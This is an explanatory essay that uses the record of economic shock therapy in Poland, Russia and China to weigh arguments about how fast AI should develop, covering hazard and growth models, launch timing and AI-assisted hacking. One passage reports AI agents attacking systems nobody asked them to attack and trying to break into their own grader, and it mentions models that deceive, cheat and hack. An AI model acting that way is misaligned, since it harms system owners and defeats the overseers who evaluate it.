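# Fast or gradual AI transitions: what the record of economic shock therapy shows

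## Shock therapy, gradualism and the dispute over the pace of AI

In shock therapy, also called the big bang, a government moves its economy to free markets by freeing prices and trade, cutting its deficit and tightening the money supply at nearly the same time, usually with a plan for early privatisation. Gradualism means making the same reforms in stages over years, by design or because politics blocks anything faster. Economists argued about the two approaches in Latin America in the 1980s. The argument grew much larger after 1989, when communist governments fell across Central and Eastern Europe and about thirty countries began to replace central planning with markets.

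Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a fast AI transformation is safer than a slow one because the world would spend less time in a dangerous state between the old order and the new. Others want to slow AI development so that safety work, law and public debate can keep up. No society has yet completed such a transformation, but many have completed the move from a planned economy to a market economy, and their reformers argued about speed in much the same terms.

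### What the reforms changed

In a planned economy the state owned nearly every sizable firm. Officials told each firm what to make, where to send it and what to charge. Prices therefore had little to do with scarcity. Planners kept bread, rent and energy cheap, and when households had more money than there were goods to buy, queues formed and shelves emptied. Firms rarely went bankrupt because the government covered their losses. State monopolies handled foreign trade.

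Liberalisation lets sellers set their own prices, private people open businesses, and firms import and export without going through a ministry. Stabilisation limits the amount of money in the economy. The government cuts subsidies and borrowing, the central bank stops printing money to cover the deficit, and interest rates rise. Privatisation moves firms into private ownership by selling them, transferring them to managers and workers, or giving citizens vouchers they can exchange for shares.

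Advocates of shock therapy wanted the first two together to prevent lasting inflation. Once a government frees prices, they jump to make up for years of shortage. A single jump does limited harm, but prices keep rising if the central bank keeps creating money for loss-making firms. Privatisation is slower by nature. A government can free prices overnight by decree, but selling thousands of factories requires buyers, valuations, property law and courts to apply it.

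Bolivia supplied the model for shock therapy. On 29 August 1985, three weeks after the election of President Víctor Paz Estenssoro, the new government issued Decree 21060. It let the currency float, ended price controls and public-sector subsidies, set a uniform 20 percent import tariff and laid off two-thirds of the staff of the state oil and tin companies. Hyperinflation soon ended. Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, the planning minister, later compared inflation to a tiger at which the hunter gets one shot. Jeffrey Sachs, the Harvard economist whose ideas the government drew on, went on to advise Poland. He dislikes the name "shock therapy" and blames journalists for it. Bolivia, however, already had private firms and working markets, so the decree only had to stop inflation. The governments of Eastern Europe also had to build a market economy.

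### Poland, Russia and China

Poland's first non-communist government took office in September 1989 with prices out of control and a foreign debt of about $42 billion. Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister, presented a reform plan on 6 October. Parliament passed ten acts in December, and the programme began on 1 January 1990. It lifted most remaining price controls, barred the central bank from financing the deficit, opened foreign trade, fixed the złoty against the dollar, backed by a $1 billion international fund, and taxed state firms that raised wages too fast. Consumer prices rose by nearly 80 percent in January. Monthly inflation was in single digits from March, but prices still rose by about 70 percent in 1991. Official output fell by about 12 percent in 1990 and 7 percent in 1991, and began to grow again in 1992. Balcerowicz had expected national income to fall by 3 percent and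 some 400,000 people to lose their jobs, but more than two million were out of work by the end of 1991.

Russia began shock therapy on 2 January 1992, a week after the Soviet Union dissolved. Yegor Gaidar, the minister in charge of economic policy under President Boris Yeltsin, freed most prices but kept controls on energy, rents and some basic foods. Prices more than tripled in the first month. The government at first cut spending hard, above all on weapons. By the summer, the central bank was lending heavily to state firms, and other former Soviet republics were still issuing credit in roubles. Consumer prices rose by about 2,500 percent during 1992 and by more than 800 percent during 1993. Output fell by roughly 15 percent in 1992, 9 percent in 1993 and 13 percent in 1994. Gaidar lost office in December 1992, two months after the government began handing out privatisation vouchers. Annual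 inflation did not fall to around 20 percent until 1996.

China had started earlier, with the Communist Party still in power and most of the population working on farms. In December 1978 the party leadership, dominated by Deng Xiaoping, turned to economic reform. Over the next five years or so, villages divided collective land among households, which owed the state a quota of grain and could sell the rest. In 1980 the government opened four special economic zones to foreign investors. In the mid-1980s it extended the quota system to industry through dual-track pricing, under which a steel mill delivered its planned output at the official price and sold anything above that at the market price. According to official figures, output grew 5 to 9 percent each year from 1979 to 1982, with inflation below 10 percent. The leadership tried to move faster once, in 1988, when it announced that it would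 free most remaining prices. Households emptied their savings accounts to stock up on goods, inflation reached almost 19 percent, and the leaders dropped the plan. The party did not adopt a "socialist market economy" as its formal goal until 1992.

Countries labelled "fast" or "gradual" carried out different reforms at different speeds. Poland freed most prices on a single day but sold its large firms slowly. Its programme of mass privatisation, the transfer of many state firms to private owners within a few years, covered only about 500 firms and did not start until 1995. Poland had also begun liberalising before the big bang. A 1988 law had opened most trades to private business, and food prices had been free since August 1989. Russia freed prices and privatised firms quickly but took four years to control inflation. China, the standard example of gradualism, broke up nearly all of its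 collective farms in about five years, while many of Russia's survived the 1990s under new legal names. Anyone who claims that speed helped or hurt a country therefore needs to specify which reform was fast.

### The dispute about AI and its three speeds

Writers on AI often use "takeoff" to mean the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A takeoff could last months or decades, whether it starts early or late. Those who favour a fast takeoff argue that if the years during the transition are dangerous, having fewer of them reduces the danger.

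Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, drew the opposite conclusion in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that risk prevention could catch up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The other was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. This is one executive's forecast, and the OpenAI incident did little damage.

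The value of a slower pace depends on how people would use the time, and Amodei's view of this had changed. He argued that when campaigners first proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. By 2026, he argued, models could deceive, cheat and hack, and researchers could learn a great deal by studying them for an extra year or two.

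Two months later, in the sequel *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The sequel describes the present as "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and gives that as a reason to slow down. Advocates of a fast takeoff also see a dangerous period, but conclude that the world should get through it quickly. The two camps disagree about whether the danger comes mainly from the length of the transition or from rushing it.

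In this dispute, "pace" can refer to three speeds. Capability growth is how quickly the best AI systems gain new abilities, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory can use them. Deployment is how quickly companies release those systems and people, firms and governments start using them. Institutional adaptation is how quickly laws, regulators, auditors, company safety practices and public understanding adjust to both.

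AI deployment and capability growth can move at different speeds. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause slows deployment but does not by itself slow capability growth, because a laboratory can go on training models and can use unreleased ones in its own research. If all training stopped tomorrow, deployment would still continue for years as businesses found uses for the models they already have.

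### Where the pace stood in late 2026

The most detailed outside evidence on capability growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models. Anthropic invited the review. Over eleven weeks, a small team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

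METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The doubling is a central estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The low end would mean hardly any acceleration, while the high end would mean Anthropic was doing almost three years' work in one. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The benchmarks also lean towards tasks with clear right answers, which much real work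 lacks. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which under US law requires a registration document, called an S-1, that tells investors about the risks. On 10 November, five days after METR published, the company went further and amended its S-1 to say that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The previous version, dated 2 November, had said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

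Under the policy, progress has doubled when one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before such help mattered. The threshold also requires that research automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and that the trend look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity is a weaker condition, since a team that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for its experiments to run.

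Anthropic may also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. It did so here, basing the determination on forecasts for future models and on the overall rate of progress. The filing does not identify those models or give a date for the expected acceleration. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier judgement concerned only that model, while the determination concerns the direction of the whole research programme.

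Outside experts disagree more about the date of the crossing than about whether AI is speeding up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already passed the mark by 15 July. METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not yet" for that date. In November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra added that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation depends mostly on that condition, and one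 measurement of a speed-up cannot show whether the next will be larger.

Efforts to slow AI development have so far been small relative to this pace. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he says that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, so the delay directly affects capability growth. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is small for the world at large. Even if all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at double speed would make what used to be 92 weeks of progress in the other 46 weeks of the year.

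Institutions are less prepared. In the November essay Amodei offered only "an early outline" of possible legislation, based on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Even the companies learn about their own pace late. Zinner found that Anthropic added to its filing on 2 November an admission that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A regulator who waits for published benchmark results will learn even later, because the research behind those results is already over when they appear.

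### Why use the post-communist cases

Advanced AI will arrive only once, so nobody will be able to compare a fast transition with a slow one. The end of central planning comes closer to allowing that comparison than most large transformations do. About thirty countries set out to build economies that run mainly on markets, and most of them started within a few years of each other. Some freed nearly all prices in a day, while others took a decade. Inflation, debt and politics pushed some governments to move quickly, so any comparison has to account for each country's initial conditions.

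The results also cover more than thirty years. The average post-communist country did not regain its 1989 income per person until about 2005, so an observer judging the results in the mid-1990s would have seen the slump and missed most of the recovery.

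## The argument that a faster AI transition shortens the period of danger

Advocates of a fast AI transition begin with the claim that it would shorten society's exposure to the risks. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, a society that completes them in five years faces the risks for less time than one that takes twenty years. The argument needs four premises to show that speed is safer.

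1. Danger accumulates with the time a society spends in the intermediate condition.
2. Going faster does not add more danger per step than it saves in time.
3. The condition on the far side is safer, and it lasts.
4. Somebody can choose the speed and carry the transition through.

Premise 1 gives the reason to hurry, since people could stay in a harmless intermediate condition as long as they liked. Premise 2 rules out the case in which haste causes more accidents than it avoids. Premise 3, about the destination, is needed because moving quickly into another dangerous condition gains little. Premise 4, about control, is needed because a government or company that starts fast and stalls halfway may lengthen the period of danger. Reformers who freed prices in a single day relied on much the same premises, with inflation and half-controlled markets as the danger.

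### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

State risk accumulates with each year spent in a given condition. Nuclear arsenals pose state risk because every year they exist carries some chance of nuclear war. Step risk comes from a change itself, no matter how long people wait to make it. Switching on an AI system far more capable than any before it carries step risk.

A reader of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019) compared the choice of speed to walking or running a fixed distance in the rain. A runner stays drier because the journey ends sooner. If the drops hung motionless in the air, the runner would hit as many of them as the walker. State risk resembles the falling rain, and step risk in its simplest form resembles the motionless drops. Haste can also make a step more dangerous, for instance when a laboratory cuts its tests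 short to release a model sooner.

A small formula combines these possibilities. Suppose a society has to cross L levels of technology and crosses g of them a year, so that the passage takes L/g years. The danger in any one year, which economists call the hazard rate, is s + c·g^k. Here s is the state risk, c sets the size of the step risk, and k measures how sharply step risk grows with speed. Multiplying the yearly hazard by the number of years gives the cumulative hazard:

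sL/g + cL·g^(k−1)

The table uses L = 10, s = 0.01 and c = 0.0025. These numbers are invented only to show how the formula behaves.

| Speed (levels a year) | Years taken | Hazard from time spent | Hazard from steps, k = 2 | Total, k = 2 | Total, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
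| 8 | 1.25 | 0.0125 | 0.200 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

With k = 2, going from speed 1 to speed 2 lowers the cumulative state risk by 0.05 and raises the step risk by 0.025, so premise 2 holds. The total hazard falls from 0.125 to 0.10, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from about 12 percent to about 9.5 percent. Going from speed 2 to speed 4 lowers the state risk by only 0.025 and raises the step risk by 0.05, so premise 2 fails and the total hazard returns to 0.125. The safest speed is the square root of s/c, which is 2 in this example. If the yearly state risk were a quarter as large, the safest speed would be 1.

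With k = 1, each step carries the same danger at any speed, so a faster transition is always safer because it only shortens the wait. Without state risk, speed would make no difference with k = 1, and the slowest transition would be the safest with k = 2. Two people who accept the same formula can therefore want opposite policies if they assume different values for s, c or k. Nobody has measured these values for AI.

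### The growth model

Aschenbrenner, now at the investment firm Situational Awareness, and Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, have turned the argument into a formal model of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), argues against earlier work that treated a society without technological progress as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, stopping progress leaves them in place. Further development can reduce the danger by producing technical remedies and making people rich enough to pay for safety.

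An earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), builds the model in stages, beginning with state risk alone, where the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Since technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once. The danger at each level is the yearly hazard multiplied by the time spent there, so doubling the speed of advance halves the danger.

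If the total hazard along the whole path is finite, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely, and speeding up improves that chance, even when it brings forward years more dangerous than the present. If the total is infinite, catastrophe will come eventually, and a temporary acceleration cannot make it more certain. Permanent stagnation keeps the hazard at its current level and so makes catastrophe inevitable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might fall a great deal, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

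This version gives no reason to believe that safer levels of technology lie ahead, but the next stage of the model does, with a "Kuznets curve" of risk. Economists use the name for a hump-shaped path. Pollution, for example, rises as a country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to want clean air and pay for it. In the model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard is proportional to A^α·x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. New technology therefore raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it.

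At first the planner sacrifices nothing, because people are poor and value each extra good highly. As they grow richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard begins to fall. Whether it falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 or below, catastrophe is eventually certain. Faster growth helps because it brings the richer, more cautious years closer, and because the prospect of a better future gives the planner a reason to protect it now.

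The draft includes a simulation that starts in 1949, when war between nuclear superpowers first became possible. Its settings are chosen so that today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year and begins to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of long-run survival from today is then about 65 percent, and a sudden leap of ten years' progress raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. That gain is large if one counts all future generations, but it leaves little margin for error, because a leap that carried a one-off risk of catastrophe above roughly 1.1 percent would cancel it.

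The last type is step risk, where the hazard depends on the speed of technological change raised to a power that corresponds to k in the table. Without a policy response, acceleration lowers total step risk if the power is below 1, leaves it unchanged if the power is 1, and raises it if the power is above 1. The middle case matches the economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger and the time between pulls doesn't matter. If the planner responds optimally and has already begun to spend on safety, the threshold moves above 1, so acceleration can reduce risk even when running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another.

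That result relies on the assumption that one safety effort protects against many experiments at once, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves call an overemphasis. Monitoring waste water for new viruses fits this assumption because it costs the same whether one laboratory or fifty are at work, but safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy does not. Much AI safety work looks more like the equipment. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered one company, and evaluators have to repeat much of such work when the models change.

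In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces cumulative risk. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes their treatment of convex hazard, where each increase in speed adds more danger than the last. In that case, faster growth raises step risk but still reduces state risk. Beyond some speed, the added step risk can outweigh the benefit of the time saved, but the safest rate stays above zero whenever state risk exists.

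2PM concludes from this that speed is the only way to reduce exposure, but the quoted passage supports a much weaker claim. In the table with k = 2, the safest speed is positive, yet a society moving at speed 4 becomes safer by slowing to 2. An advocate of acceleration therefore has to show that the world is currently moving more slowly than the safest speed. The model alone cannot settle that for AI, because its answer depends on quantities that nobody knows.

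### Whether wealth buys safety

The growth model assumes that policy keeps up with technology. The conference slides *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, January 2025) show what can happen when it does not. In this example, safety policy improves on a fixed timetable however fast technology advances, while the hazard rises in proportion to technology. If technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows faster, with time to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero.

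This case resembles the AI dispute more closely than the perfect-planner version does. The favourable results apply to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk speeds up together. But an AI laboratory that doubles its pace does not double the pace of legislatures, courts and safety auditors. Anthropic admits that it noticed one significant acceleration only after it had happened.

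A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post quotes a broader objection to his first draft from Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk. The model treats safety policy as a joint decision by all humanity, weighing consumption against danger. In Shulman's view, this means "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that made decisions this way would have no nuclear weapons, because nobody would need to deter anyone. It would have prepared properly for a coronavirus pandemic after SARS, and its AI companies would feel no competitive pressure to risk other people's lives.

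The objection weakens the link between wealth and safety. A country that reduces a global risk pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so it spends too little however rich it is. Countries at any level of income may also accept dangerous technology because they fear a rival. The objection affects premise 4 too, because no single government or company sets the speed in a race.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this. They write that poor policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration, and cite later work in which Shulman and a co-author argue that actual policy is far from optimal. They reply that slowing down reduces risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the gains from growth. They add that their argument doesn't support opponents of regulation, because growth makes the world in their model safer mainly through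 strict rules on dangerous technology.

The timescale is another problem. Another commenter on leopold's post noted that the early draft's graphs covered hundreds of years, and that faster growth appeared to come with a higher risk of extinction for the first hundred, with the benefit arriving only later. If the decisive AI systems arrive within a few decades, the world may face them while the risk is still rising. A defender of the model replied that different settings, such as a higher growth rate, would shorten the rise and fall in risk to decades, but agreed that the long-term benefits would never arrive if AI caused a catastrophe first.

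A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly suggests that the argument fails if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high. With pure state risk and no way to lower the peak, its height does not affect the choice of speed, because crossing a dangerous period quickly is still better than crossing it slowly. The height matters a great deal if people can use the time before the peak to lower it. The commenter favours devoting a larger share of resources to safety without slowing growth, which would lower the peak if the spending bought real protection.

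The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained criticism of premise 3. The idea that humanity is passing through a short dangerous era before a long safe one is called the "time of perils", after a phrase by the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad asked what it would take for efforts to reduce extinction risk now to have astronomical value. The paper was not about speed, but his answer applies to the case for hurrying, which also depends on a better future beyond the danger.

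Thorstad found that the perilous period has to be short and the risk afterwards very low. With a 20 percent risk of extinction per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two such centuries but only about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten. If the risk then stays at 20 percent, the expected future is worth only about four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk falls to 0.1 percent. A modest drop in risk after the perilous period would therefore not be enough. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false.

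The Kuznets curve is one answer to Thorstad because it explains why risk might fall. *Summary*, a forum post, reports that Thorstad considered this the best argument for the hypothesis. It also reports an objection to the early version, which treated consumption as the source of danger even though the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism. In that model, the hazard does rise directly with technology, and only the planner's sacrifices reduce it. The reduction still depends on people using their wealth for protection, so Shulman's objection remains.

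AI itself might also bring the period of danger to an end. A superintelligent system that reliably served human interests could help prevent wars and counter new weapons. But this depends on the system being reliable, and building it is the step people fear most. In a fast transition, people would still have to decide how much risk to take in building the system before they could count on its protection.

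### When to launch a dangerous system

The growth model treats technology as a single whole. Other models are used to work out when to launch one system that could either protect humanity or destroy it. Binder proposed a minimal version in 2021, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In his model, each year of waiting exposes the world to a background hazard but also gives researchers time to make the launch safer. Binder's rule is to wait until the proportional improvement in safety equals the background hazard.

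If h is the background hazard per year and p is the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe, the chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until launch multiplied by 1 − p. Waiting another year reduces the chance of surviving until launch by a proportion h but increases 1 − p. If research lowers p by a steady 10 percent a year, waiting improves the odds of a good outcome as long as 0.1p/(1 − p) is larger than h. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, that holds until the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent.

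The strength of the argument depends mostly on the estimate of background hazard. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses figures from *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 per century. If that were the only background danger, h would be about 0.001 percent a year and the acceptable launch risk about 0.01 percent. The article estimates that a year's delay would lower AI risk by about 1 percent and raise natural extinction risk by only 0.0001 percent. It concludes that delay is safer even with nuclear war and climate change included. On these figures, premise 1 is true but gives little reason to hurry, unless partly developed AI is itself a large source of state risk.

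Bostrom's model favours a shorter wait because its background hazard is a person's ordinary chance of dying, rather than a small yearly chance that humanity ends. He considers only people alive now and aims to maximise their expected years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other medical causes, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring medicine that could prevent most of those deaths.

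The simplest version compares launching at once with never launching. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately. Under these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy if the chance of failure is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

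The 97 percent figure comes almost entirely from assuming 1,400 years of remaining life. If success extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the maximum acceptable risk under the same formula would be 33 percent. The formula also gives the same value to a 97 percent chance that everybody dies and a certainty that 97 percent of people die while the survivors live to a great age, though many people would judge those two prospects very differently.

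Bostrom next lets the launch risk fall while people wait, since never launching is seldom the only alternative to launching now. His tables of optimal delay cover starting risks from 1 to 99 percent and a wide range of rates of safety progress. When the starting risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. At higher risks the best delay is longer, but it is typically under ten years unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. If disaster is nearly certain and there is almost no safety progress, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

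In the model, very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, while moderate progress produces the longest delays. With a starting risk of 50 percent and the life expectancies above, the best delay is zero if research removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, because the reduction in risk does not justify the deaths caused by waiting. At 10 percent a year the best delay is about nine years. At 90 percent it is less than two, because the risk soon becomes too small to justify more waiting.

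The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. A decision-maker who discounts future years by 3 percent a year gives up less by waiting, and so waits longer. The best date is also later if the thousandth year of life is treated as worth less than the fiftieth. It is earlier if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

### Fast development and a pause before launch

Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a version of the argument that divides the wait into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can build the full system yet, so safety researchers study weaker models and try to guess which methods will carry over. In Phase 2, the system exists but its makers have not deployed it widely. Researchers can examine it directly, test it in confined settings and perhaps use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that safety improves very quickly in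 the first weeks or months of Phase 2, a little more slowly for about a year, and then at a diminishing rate.

Under these assumptions, the best plan in many scenarios is to reach Phase 2 quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. If the decision-maker can also shorten Phase 1, it is often worth doing so to reach the productive research sooner. In one scenario Phase 1 would normally last five years, but for some starting risks the best plan is to launch after only 1.3 years.

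This recommendation is to speed up only capability growth and to delay deployment. It depends on a guess about when safety research is most productive. Amodei used a related argument for the opposite policy. He argued that by 2026 models had become capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, so it was time to slow down. Both arguments rest on the view that researchers learn most from powerful systems. They differ on whether today's systems are powerful enough, and on whether a developer that has reached full capability will still control the system it wants to study.

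Bostrom also considers tests that show how dangerous a system is. With such tests, launching early if the results are good and waiting if they are bad is better than fixing a launch date in advance. The simulated tests can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but usually not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Their value also depends on whether the people in charge will let the results change their decision, which is premise 4 again.

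The practical case is weakest in assuming that someone can control the timing. Bostrom writes that the analysis treats the date as something the world can choose, when nobody has full control and different actors want different things. He therefore does not recommend a particular policy, and he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. The plan to move fast and then stop at the most valuable moment may be especially hard to carry out, because a company that had just overtaken its rivals would have to leave its best product unused while they caught up.

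In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's choice of whom to count. Bostrom's paper leaves out the people who might live in the distant future, though his earlier work gave them great weight. Bostrom is open about the restriction, but Haggstrom thinks it works as a "deniability clause" that lets an author publish a reckless conclusion without taking responsibility for it. The restriction does determine the result. If future generations are included, a ten-year delay would lose a tiny part of the possible future, while extinction would destroy all of it, which can make much longer delays worthwhile. Bostrom notes that his own 2003 article reached that conclusion.

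Haggstrom also argues that the model ignores what living people want. Most would refuse a substantial chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and many care about what happens after their death. Bostrom suggests that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents roughly cancel out, but this leaves aside concern for people not yet born. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

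The model has gaps even for someone who cares only about people now alive. In the basic version, only superintelligence can lengthen life. Bostrom also tests a sharp fall in death rates from other causes and finds that it lengthens the best pause, though not dramatically at a 3 percent discount rate. But the paper does not estimate how likely medicine is to produce such a fall without superintelligence. It also treats universal death as the worst result of a failed launch and very long life for everyone as the result of a successful one. A small group that controlled the technology might keep the benefits for itself or use the technology to dominate everyone else.

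### Cyberattacks as a case of state risk

In the autumn of 2026, people could directly observe one danger from partly developed AI, a rise in AI-assisted hacking. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

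This is a fairly pure state risk. Attackers already have the models, so each further month would bring more attacks even if AI development paused. An advocate of speed can add that more capable AI could find and repair software weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Bostrom lists longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI among the possible downsides of a pause.

Faster development would also give attackers better tools sooner, so whether it shortened the period of danger would depend on how quickly defenders put their own tools to use. The agency's finding suggests that the immediate problem is adoption rather than capability, since defences that would stop most attacks already exist but many organisations have not adopted them. Better models would not remove the time needed to update old systems, train staff and change suppliers. In the growth model's terms, the pace of technology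 affects the hazard more than it affects protection.

The attacks also expose a weakness in the simple formula, which holds state risk constant at s. If defenders improve their security while the available models stay much the same, the yearly danger falls and each year of waiting adds less risk. If attackers receive a stronger open model every few months, the danger may keep rising and the defenders may never catch up. Bostrom thinks near-superintelligent AI is more likely to raise death rates at first than to lower them, and treats this as a reason to keep the pause before launch short. But in his model, even doubling the death rate changes the best length of pause only modestly, and cyberattacks would have to become far deadlier to double the death rate. Adopting ordinary security measures faster would reduce the danger seen in the autumn of 2026 more reliably than advancing frontier AI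 faster, because it would not also equip the attackers.

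## Economic models of how fast to reform

When the Berlin Wall fell, economists had no ready theory of how to turn a planned economy into a market one. *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics* (Roland 2001) lists what surprised them over the next decade, including the huge fall in output after governments freed prices, the spread of organised crime and the long boom in China. Economists built most of the models of reform speed in the early 1990s, when they had little evidence of how reforms had turned out.

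In the hazard formula for AI, the danger of waiting and the danger of moving are given numbers. The transition economists tried to explain the sources of such dangers by studying how long voters stay patient, whether one reform works without the others, what a government learns from a trial, and how quickly private firms can hire workers from the state sector. Economists who study AI have since used several of these mechanisms.

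### A brief period of opportunity

In an interview with the IMF (2017), Balcerowicz gave several reasons why Poland reformed so quickly. Hyperinflation forced the government to slow the printing of money at once. Earlier reforms under socialism had convinced his team that "the initial dose of changes must be very large and very quick", with the major changes starting at about the same time. He also believed that a breakthrough like Poland's opens a short period of "extraordinary politics", in which people are more willing than usual to accept radical change. When that period ends, industries, unions and parties go back to defending their own interests. A government that spreads its programme over ten years has to pass most of it under those conditions.

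The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik explained in 1991 why voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Suppose that under a reform, 60 of 100 voters would gain 5 each and the other 40 would lose 4 each, for a net gain of 140. Forty voters know that they will gain. The remaining 60 know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose 1 on average ((20 × 5 − 40 × 4)/60 = −1), and all 60 vote against the reform. If the government passes it anyway, the 60 voters who gain will vote to keep it once the results are known.

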